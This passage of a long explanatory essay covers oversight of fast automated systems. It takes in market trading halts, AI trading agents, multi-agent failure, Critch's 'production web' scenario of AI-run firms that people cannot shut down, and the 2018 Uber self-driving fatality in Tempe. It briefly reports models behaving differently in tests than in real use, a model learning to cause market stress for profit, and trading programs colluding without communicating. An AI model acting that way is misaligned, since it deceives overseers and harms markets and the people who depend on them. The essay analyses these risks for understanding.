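A second problem followed at about 9:36, when several tokens that should have kept a stable value fell sharply on Binance. One of them, USDe, is designed to be worth one dollar. It dropped to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Traders had pledged these tokens as security for their borrowing, and Binance valued them at the prices on its own exchange, so the fall set off more liquidations. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. A band tied to prices on several exchanges might have prevented these liquidations, because the fall was local.

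Holders of US shares could not sell until Monday, and they were better off for it. Trump softened his tone over the weekend, and the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5 per cent when trading resumed. The news could equally have got worse, but investors would still have had two days to think about it, with no program selling their shares in the meantime.

### Slowing the machines

Some economists would rather change how markets trade every day than halt them in emergencies. Most exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader can profit from being first by a millionth of a second. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price.

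A market maker is offering to sell a fund at $100.00 when the futures price jumps and the fund becomes worth $100.05. She sends a message to cancel her offer, while ten rivals send orders to buy at the old price. If all eleven are equally fast, her message has one chance in eleven of arriving first. She expects to lose many such races, so she charges every customer a little more. In a batch auction, a trader who is 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or 0.01 per cent of the time. Even then, rivals have to outbid one another for the cheap shares, which pushes up the price she receives.

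Budish and colleagues found that competition in these races cut the typical duration of a price gap between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but hardly changed the profit from each gap.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They obtained the London Stock Exchange's messages for 43 trading days in 2015. These included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out, so they could see who had lost each race as well as who had won. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds. For the largest companies, there was about one race per minute in each company's shares, and races made up about a fifth of all trading. The average race was worth very little, but they estimated that ending the races would cut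 investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of about 38 miles of optical fibre. The delay gives IEX time to update the prices of certain orders that follow the wider market before a faster trader can take advantage of an old price.

Neither measure gives a person time to intervene. Johnson and colleagues used as their benchmark a chess grandmaster, who needs 650 milliseconds to see a threat, more than 1,800 times as long as the IEX delay. If all of Knight Capital's orders had passed through a delay of that length, it would have held back less than $1,000 of the firm's unwanted positions at any moment. With an auction every tenth of a second, Knight's router could have taken part in 27,000 auctions during its forty-five-minute malfunction.

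| Measure | Delay | What a person can do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IEX coil | 0.00035 seconds | Nothing |
| Proposed batch auction | 0.1 seconds | Nothing |
| Limit state | 15 seconds | Carry out a plan made earlier |
| Pause in one share | 5 minutes | Look for news, check data, cancel orders |
| Market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Consult colleagues and other firms |

Batch auctions could still help oversight indirectly. Budish and colleagues argued that a firm in a speed race has a reason to leave out error checks, because each check takes time. If a few microseconds no longer matter, the firm has time to compare each order with its limits before sending it. This would make automatic checks more thorough, but someone would still have to install them. Knight's main failure was that it had a limit but had not connected it.

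Auctions could also be far enough apart for people to follow. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading, as most large exchanges had already done. A person can notice a strange price in five seconds but can rarely explain it in that time. Auctions would have to be minutes apart to allow for that, and investors would have to accept the wait every day to guard against a rare failure.

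### What makes a market easy to pause

A halt works best if every exchange has to obey it. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares so that its market makers could look for buyers, while other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Schapiro told the Senate Banking Committee that some people thought the slowdown had attracted buyers, while others thought it had sent orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. A cryptocurrency exchange that stopped alone would face the same problem, and its customers could not close their positions while prices moved elsewhere.

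It also helps if exchanges can cancel trades that arrive after a halt begins. In March 2020 about 5,000 options trades arrived late, and the options exchanges cancelled them under their existing rules. Trading did not have to stop within a millisecond, because the late trades did no lasting harm. Cancellation is much harder once a seller has spent the money or moved it out of reach, as a cryptocurrency trader can do within minutes.

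Waiting usually does little harm to someone who owns shares for years. It does more harm to a trader who has bought a fund and cannot sell the shares the fund holds, or a borrower who must raise cash by the end of the day. Partly for such reasons, exchanges have shortened the first halt from an hour in 1988 to 15 minutes now. When they first shortened it, in 1996, they pointed out that their technology could handle large order imbalances faster than before. People may not work out what has gone wrong any faster than in 1988, so a shorter halt makes them rely more on preparation.

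## AI in trading today, and the scenario of an economy run by machines

Regulators designed trading halts and price bands for markets in which most programs follow fixed rules. Many trading firms now also use AI, mostly for forecasts and research. A bad forecast causes no losses until someone acts on it, so the danger depends on how far firms let AI place trades.

### Who decides to trade

Trading firms have used machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past data, for many years. Language models are newer to finance. They take seconds to answer, so they cannot compete in races that last a few millionths of a second. But they can read the news and decide what a fund should hold, while a faster program places the orders.

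The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) draws on the Bank's conversations with high-frequency firms and hedge funds, which mostly built their own models and used them to predict prices. Where they used neural networks, the output was generally subject to fixed rules and human oversight before it reached the market. At a firm that trades thousands of times a day, a person can hardly approve each order, so they presumably approve the strategy and its limits.

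Some firms were experimenting with networks that would run a whole strategy. Such a network has to decide when to buy, how much to buy and how to respond to other traders. Learning this takes far more data than learning to predict a price, and the network may behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in its training data. The Bank concluded that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widely used.

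The most recent figures come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80 per cent of firms that answered the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so these figures may include agents that chase missing paperwork as well as agents that buy shares. In the 2024 survey, firms described 2 per cent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous, but that was a share of uses, not of firms, so it cannot be compared directly with the 2026 figure.

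Other official evidence is less precise. The International Monetary Fund found in 2024 that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms related to AI, but this is a measure of research rather than use. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, reported in 2025 that firms used AI to support algorithmic trading, investment research and automated advice. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, found that most authorities had only begun to monitor the adoption of AI and lacked comparable data.

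In April 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Two months later, in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, she predicted that AI agents would come to devise and execute trading strategies. Firms were then using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, she said, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, still judged that firms made only limited use of agents in their most important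 functions. The Bank's warnings about AI traders are therefore forecasts, and no regulator has yet blamed a market crash on AI traders.

### How AI could tighten coupling

One concern is that similar models will react alike. Imagine 100 firms, each with a 5 per cent chance of selling its shares in a given hour. If they decide independently, five will sell on average, and the chance that 20 or more sell together is roughly one in ten million. If all 100 rent the same model and it gives them the same answer, there is a 5 per cent chance that every firm sells. With five models that decide independently, each serving 20 firms, the chance that at least 20 firms sell is about 23 per cent. An inspector who visited any one firm would find the same 5 per cent risk in all three cases.

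Real firms hold different assets and would give the same model different instructions, so its answers would vary. The argument is also weaker for the fastest part of the market, because the Bank found that trading firms mostly build their own models. It applies better to the banks, funds and company treasurers who rent a language model. Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, notes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that only a handful of suppliers make the most advanced models, and expects most private and public institutions to end up running the same few.

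A shared supplier can also fail. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused computer outages around the world, including at banks and payment firms. If many firms relied on one model to decide what to buy, an outage could take them all out of the market at once, much as buyers withdrew in May 2010 because they were uncertain about prices.

Learning systems may also find strategies that nobody specified. The Bank gives the example of a model that learns it makes more money when markets are under stress, and so acts to make stress more likely. Rewarding the model for profit would be enough to cause this. A kill switch would stop it immediately, but someone would first have to recognise what it was doing, and to its owner it would look like a successful strategy.

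AI could also loosen some of these connections. A firm that measures its risks better may not have to sell in a panic, and funds that tailor portfolios to each client may hold more varied assets. The Bank considers the overall effect on markets uncertain.

### A crisis in minutes

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), writing for a network of European financial economists, argue that AI will make crises faster. In their account, a financial firm facing a shock has two basic choices, to run or to stay. Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, which will repay 100 next year. If they all keep it, each gets 100. If they all try to sell today, the first may get 98 and the last 70. A fund should therefore stay if it expects the others to stay, but run first if it expects them to run.

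People usually take days to settle this because they wait for data, telephone one another and call meetings. AI systems could read the same data and reach a firm decision almost at once. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. AI could also decide just as quickly to stay, and then a small shock might fade sooner than it does now.

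Recent crises that did not involve AI support part of the argument. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. They could move money with a phone and learn within minutes that others were doing so. Fast payments and fast news had already removed most of the delay, and what remained was the time people took to decide, which AI would shorten.

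Central banks have needed more time than this to intervene. When British government bonds fell sharply after the budget announcement of 23 September 2022, pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to sell them, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds five days later and stopped the spiral. If the forced sales had taken only an hour, the Bank would have acted too late.

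Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want authorities to run their own AI and connect it to the AI of private firms, so that they can ask how those systems would react to a shock. They also propose triggered facilities, which are promises of support that take effect automatically. A central bank might commit in advance to buy a certain bond if its price falls by 10 per cent in a day, say from 100 to 90. The support would come quickly, and the promise of it could prevent some runs, because a program that predicts the central bank will buy at 90 has less reason to sell at 92 to avoid getting 70 later.

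Traders who know that a central bank will buy bonds at 90 can take larger risks, or push the price down to trigger the purchases and profit from them. An automatic rule would also apply whether the price fell because of panic or for good reason, such as news that the borrower is insolvent. In the second case, taxpayers would buy bad bonds from better-informed sellers. The central bank could limit the damage by capping its automatic purchases and leaving its staff to decide on anything more.

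The links between AI systems raise a different problem. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes Breeden on evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so a firm's model might indicate in tests that it would stay in the market, then pull out in real use. Danielsson expects authorities to end up with the same few models as everyone else, in which case their AI may make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

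Breeden said in the same speech that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a collapse. Existing halts respond to falling prices, whoever is selling. A halt for AI alone would require exchanges to know which orders came from AI. Business Quarter reports that firms still have to work out how to identify which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

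### Experiments with artificial traders

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents might collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The main evidence is a simulation by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, 2025).

A hypothetical example with two traders shows what collusion means here. Both know a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they order raises the price by $1.

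| Orders | Profit of the first trader | Profit of the second trader |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 shares each | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 shares each | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 and 3,000 shares | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If they compete, both order 4,000. Both would do better if each ordered 3,000, but each is then tempted to order more. Human traders would need some kind of understanding to resist the temptation, and regulators can look for the messages in which the traders reached it.

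Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in a standard market model with simple learning programs. Each program kept updating its estimate of what each possible order would earn, usually chose the best one and occasionally tried another at random. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively, and earned more than competing traders would have.

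The programs came to hold back their orders in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, a program could infer from the price that a rival had ordered too much. It then punished the rival by trading aggressively for a while, and the threat of this kept both from over-ordering. When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders sometimes lost badly through bad luck. After such a loss, a program stopped placing large orders and so never learned that they were profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all came to avoid large orders.

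This second route is difficult for regulators because there is no threat to detect, only several programs making the same mistake. But the programs needed a huge number of rounds to learn, and the rules of their market stayed fixed. A live market changes while a program learns, and a firm would probably switch off a program that spent months losing money on random trades. Dou and colleagues showed that programs can collude without communicating, but they did not show that this happens on any exchange.

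A test of herding, in which traders ignore what they know and follow the crowd, gave more reassuring results. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), a Federal Reserve paper by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, used language models to repeat an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader in turn sees the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing.

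In the basic version, following the crowd is a mistake. The price starts at 50. If the first trader buys, she probably had a good hint, so the price rises to 70. If the next trader has a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average. He should sell at 70, even though the only other trader bought. The professionals made the rational choice about half the time, while the language models made it in roughly 60 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and relied more on their own hints than the professionals did. Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in a version where copying others could be profitable.

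The experiment measured how much traders copy one another, whereas the Bank worries mainly about traders using similar models. In the game every trader gets a separate hint. If 1,000 funds ask the same model about the same news, they all get the same hint and may sell together without watching one another. Hansen and Lee's models also faced known odds and a price set by a formula, with no borrowed money and no customers demanding repayment.

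In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira put language models with different instructions into a simulated exchange with an order book. The models kept to their instructions, such as to buy underpriced shares or follow trends, and the market produced both bubbles and sensible prices. This suggests that instructions strongly affect how models trade, and that one popular but badly written instruction could make many agents act alike.

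In a small contest in October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on their own, with the same data and instructions. Two finished with a profit and four lost about 30 per cent or more, so the models evidently did not all trade the same way, at least in this contest. It lasted only a few weeks, and the sums were far too small to move the market, so it could not show how the models would behave if their trades did.

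The most relevant test has not yet produced results. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to the project summary, *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), researchers will compare them with rule-based traders, look for the causes of correlated behaviour and examine what happens under stress. Even a good result will be weak evidence about models released after the test, or about instructions that firms keep secret.

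### Programs that react to each other

Similar trouble can arise outside finance. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes harm that results when automated systems interact without their owners knowing about one another. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each used a simple program to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, until one copy was listed at $23,698,655.93.

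The programs changed their prices once a day. At that pace, a $20 book passes $2 million in about seven weeks. Chiodo and Müller calculate that with ten changes a second, it would take less than five seconds. The error did no real harm, and would have done none at the faster speed, because a person still had to decide to buy the book. If the buyer had been a program set to buy the book at any price, someone would have lost a large amount of money.

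Their other main example is about electricity. Several suppliers might each control their customers' car chargers and decide to switch them on at 2 a.m., when demand is low. If they all do so at once, demand jumps and may destabilise the grid. This could happen even if the suppliers use different software, because each could follow the same sensible reasoning without knowing the others' plans.

Chiodo and Müller propose registers of important automated systems, licences for the people who build or run them, and automatic shut-offs for systems that suddenly behave abnormally. They argue that registers help more than one might expect, because the number of possible pairs among *N* systems is

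*(N² − N) ÷ 2.*

Twenty systems make 190 pairs and ten make 45, so dealing with half the systems removes about three-quarters of the pairs. This count overstates the benefit where most systems never meet, or where they interact through one shared price. The claim that a shut-off on one side is enough to stop a collision was true of the two booksellers, but not of the firms that stopped buying shares in May 2010.

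*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts such failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. In this scheme, the car chargers failed to coordinate and Dou's traders colluded. The paper also discusses selection pressure, where competition may favour agents with traits their users would not have chosen, such as a willingness to act without asking. Much of its evidence comes from simulations and simpler programs. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) provides more recent support, noting that incidents in the second half of the year had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

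### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined where this might lead in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that helps managers and then replaces them. Companies with fewer people make deals faster and outgrow their rivals. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade increasingly with each other, until they form a self-sufficient "production web". The firms' goals are slightly wrong for people, but by the time people are sure of this, they depend on the web and cannot shut it down. The web eventually uses up resources that humans need to survive.

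No single company or machine plans this. Critch argues that the process would continue whichever firms took part, because a competitor would replace any firm that refused to automate. But speed matters much more to some steps in the scenario than to others.

| Step | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Companies hand decisions to AI | Competition |
| Automated companies trade mostly with each other | Speed |
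| Together they supply all their own needs | Robots and physical construction |
| People don't notice that the goals are wrong | Poor understanding |
| People who notice do not stop it | Money and rivalry |
| People who want to stop it cannot | Dependence |

Financial markets have already gone through something like the first two steps, as faster programs replaced most human market makers. Other industries have less reason to hurry. A builder who buys steel for delivery in March gains little by agreeing the price in a microsecond. The law also slows the first step. British rules make named senior managers at financial firms personally accountable, which gives them a reason to keep a veto.

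The third step is the weakest as an argument about speed. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and they need land, permits and connections that people can refuse. The web would also need robots that could do nearly all physical work. Such robots may come, but a government would have months or years to react to each new plant, far longer than it has in a market crash.

The later steps would therefore fail for other reasons. Shareholders would see rising profits and have no obvious cause for alarm, like Wiener's factory owner before he discovered the unsold bottles. A government that suspected a problem would lose tax revenue and jobs by acting alone, while its neighbours kept theirs. Once automated firms supplied most food and electricity, the web would have no safe state, however slowly it had grown, because switching the firms off would endanger the people the shutdown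 was meant to protect.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether this could happen if each AI system really served its owner. Such a system would presumably warn its owner that the web was heading for disaster, and well-advised owners could agree on rules. He thought the scenario required AI systems that failed their own users, so making individual systems trustworthy would remove most of the danger. Critch thought this would not be enough, because owners can each get what they asked for and still ruin something they share.

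Overfishing partly supports each view. Every crew may know that the fish stock is collapsing and still have no reason to stop unless the others do. Some fisheries have nonetheless recovered after governments agreed on quotas. Those governments had time to negotiate and could count boats and fish. Christiano's reply depends on people having the time and information to make such an agreement, and on their governments still answering to them.

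*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, doubts the last of these. It argues that companies and states have served ordinary people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates most of the tax revenue, people lose some of their leverage over companies and states, even if they keep the right to vote. This could take decades, and faster human reactions would not help. The argument is largely theoretical. Its nearest precedent is states that depend on oil revenue, and these differ widely in how they treat their citizens.

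A pre-set limit could deal with the step that does depend on speed. A government might require a person to approve any contract between automated companies above a certain value, or make such contracts wait a day before they take effect. A day's delay would do little harm to contracts for steel or land. Companies could split a large contract into many small ones, as the fund company's program split its sale in 2010, so the limit would have to apply to the total. To enforce it, regulators would need to know which companies have no person making decisions, and they could learn this from a register like the one Chiodo and Müller propose.

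## The safety driver in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had little to do except watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, whereas traders and reactor operators have other work to do while their machines run. The car's software used machine learning, a form of AI, to recognise objects, and fixed rules to determine when it could brake hard.

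### The last six seconds

The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and software, and it was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
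|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | |
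| 1.2 | Bicycle directly ahead; a one-second block on braking begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The block ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which switches off the self-driving system |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

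### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for dangers that did not exist, so they programmed it to wait one second whenever avoiding a collision would need very hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the driver could take over. But the car did not alert the driver when the second began.

If the danger remained after the second, the car braked as hard as its rules allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed only gently, even though a slower impact is less likely to kill. Police tests showed that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road. Assuming the brakes took 0.3 seconds to reach full force, a car that began braking fully 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

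The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

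Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated limit for the pedestrian function. But Thatcham, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

Uber had removed an automatic brake that could act within a second and relied on a person instead. Each car had also carried a second employee until about five months before the crash. Uber then gave that employee's job to the driver as well, so that it could run more cars.

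### What an attentive driver could have done

The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but a human driver had less time than that because the car was still leaving a curve, where drivers do not normally look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) away, when Herzberg had just entered the next lane. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

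Most people can probably react that quickly. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from an alert or a visible danger until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, or 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.

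Suppose a driver sees Herzberg as the car reaches the straight and brakes 2.25 seconds later. With the same brakes as before, the car stops two or three metres short of her. If the driver takes one second longer, the car hits her at more than 35 mph. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but with almost no time to spare.

The averages may also be too optimistic for Tempe. In most of the experiments the car asked the driver to take over, whereas Vasquez heard nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact. Only five of the studies used real cars. Many participants practised the same manoeuvre several times and were about a second faster on the second attempt. The averages excluded people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results could not show how much time is safe, since the slowest drivers cause the accidents.

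A supervisor also has to decide whether to intervene, which an ordinary driver does not. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene in an emergency only when a collision was imminent. A safety driver who saw Herzberg might have waited to see whether the car would slow down by itself, and half a second of waiting would have used up the margin.

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo studied this problem on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their 106 participants supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers were also told about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

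Some drivers who hit the garbage bag may have thought it was harmless, and people may take more risks on a test track than on a public road. But other drivers hit the car. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond sooner. Only drivers who had trusted their own car to avoid the object crashed.

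### Watching for rare faults

The drivers in Volvo's study were at least looking at the road, but keeping people's attention there is a separate problem. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on such experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour.

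Drivers have more to look at than a blank dial, and the evidence is more mixed. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulator study in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Over 40 minutes, people supervising an automated car did about as well overall as people driving by hand, but their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined more.

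Lee and colleagues had 48 people drive through a simulated town by hand and also supervise a self-driving car there, by day and after dark. Most participants reacted before a possible hazard, such as a pedestrian approaching the road, became a real one when they were driving, but tended to react afterwards when they were supervising. The researchers had told them that the car could not detect hazards, so misplaced trust cannot easily explain the delay. People who are already controlling a car can slow down slightly just in case, while a supervisor has to interrupt the machine to do so.

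People also check a machine's advice less carefully than they should. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The radiologists were not rushed and the images were static, so slowing a system down does not by itself remove automation bias.

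Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 studies of the problem in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025). They found that explanations of an AI system's output often made people more comfortable with it without making their decisions more accurate. Getting people to check the output for themselves worked better. People can do that with a mammogram, and perhaps with some of the actions AI agents ask them to approve, but a driver has no time for a separate check.

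### The person who must rescue the machine

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. It takes over the easy parts, so the operator practises less. When the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening, and the operator needs more skill than average. She also noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, which someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do.

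This problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because the operator has to act less often. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She recommended that operators regularly control the system by hand or practice in a simulator. But she thought people could not handle failures that develop within seconds and without warning. She argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

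A study of doctors supports her point about practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline.

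Bainbridge's argument about monitoring fits the Tempe accident better than lack of practice does. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor. Braking for a pedestrian is also a simple skill that people rarely lose.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, can also add to the problem they address. Uber's rules required drivers to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Few people could keep that up for hours, and managers rarely checked.

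### Poor discipline or an impossible task

Vasquez was much less attentive than an ordinary tired monitor. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Fading attention cannot explain this, because the show had started before the car left the garage. Lauren Smiley reported in *Wired* in 2022 that, according to Vasquez's lawyers, she was only listening to the show and had been checking messages on her work phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road.

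Safety drivers could supervise the cars successfully most of the time. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their drivers often encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In the 18 months before the accident, Uber recorded only two incidents in which a car in self-driving mode hit something.

Other Uber drivers besides Vasquez had looked at their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, although it seldom reviewed the videos from its cars unless someone had reported a problem. It retrained nine of them and dismissed nine. In 2013, Google employees tested a car that could drive itself on motorways. Google had told them to pay attention and was filming them. According to Reuters, some still put on make-up or used their phones and one fell asleep, and the company abandoned the idea of a car that needs a supervising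 driver.

Both explanations are therefore partly right. Better discipline would probably have saved Herzberg, but a company with hundreds of drivers has to expect lapses. Even if every driver is conscientious and misses only 2 per cent of the emergencies that the car cannot handle, they will miss 20 in every 1,000. Stricter supervision can lower that figure, but the company needs a second safeguard, such as Volvo's brakes, for the rest.

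### Cars that depend less on the driver

Uber added such safeguards before it resumed testing in December 2018. It kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, removed the one-second delay, put two employees in each car and limited the cars to 25 mph. At that speed, a car would take 6.6 seconds to cover the 74 metres that the car in Tempe covered in 3.9 seconds, and it would need much less room to stop.

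Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to warn drivers who look away for too long. Above 50 km/h, the warning must come within 3.5 seconds of the driver looking down. In Tempe, it would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. With an average reaction time for an emergency, Vasquez would have braked a quarter of a second before hitting Herzberg. The warning would have helped more during her earlier glances, especially if it had also alerted her manager.

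A United Nations regulation that many countries apply allows some cars to drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car needs the driver back, it must normally give at least ten seconds' notice, then slow to a stop if nobody responds. Zhang and colleagues cite some earlier reviews that considered ten seconds adequate and less than seven too short for a fully distracted driver. The notice works for a foreseeable event, such as the end of a motorway, but if an obstacle appears suddenly, the car has to react by itself.

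Stopping is also not always simple, because a car's safe state, unlike a reactor's, depends on who is near it at that moment. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, and the taxi then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

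Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, uses remote staff as advisers. If a car requests help with a closed lane, for instance, a staff member can answer a question or suggest a route while the car continues to steer and brake. The staff don't have to react to pedestrians over a video link, and the car can usually wait for an answer.

A few advisers can look after many cars only if the cars do not all need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and many Waymo cars requested confirmation from staff at once. The requests piled up, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic.

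### Who took the blame

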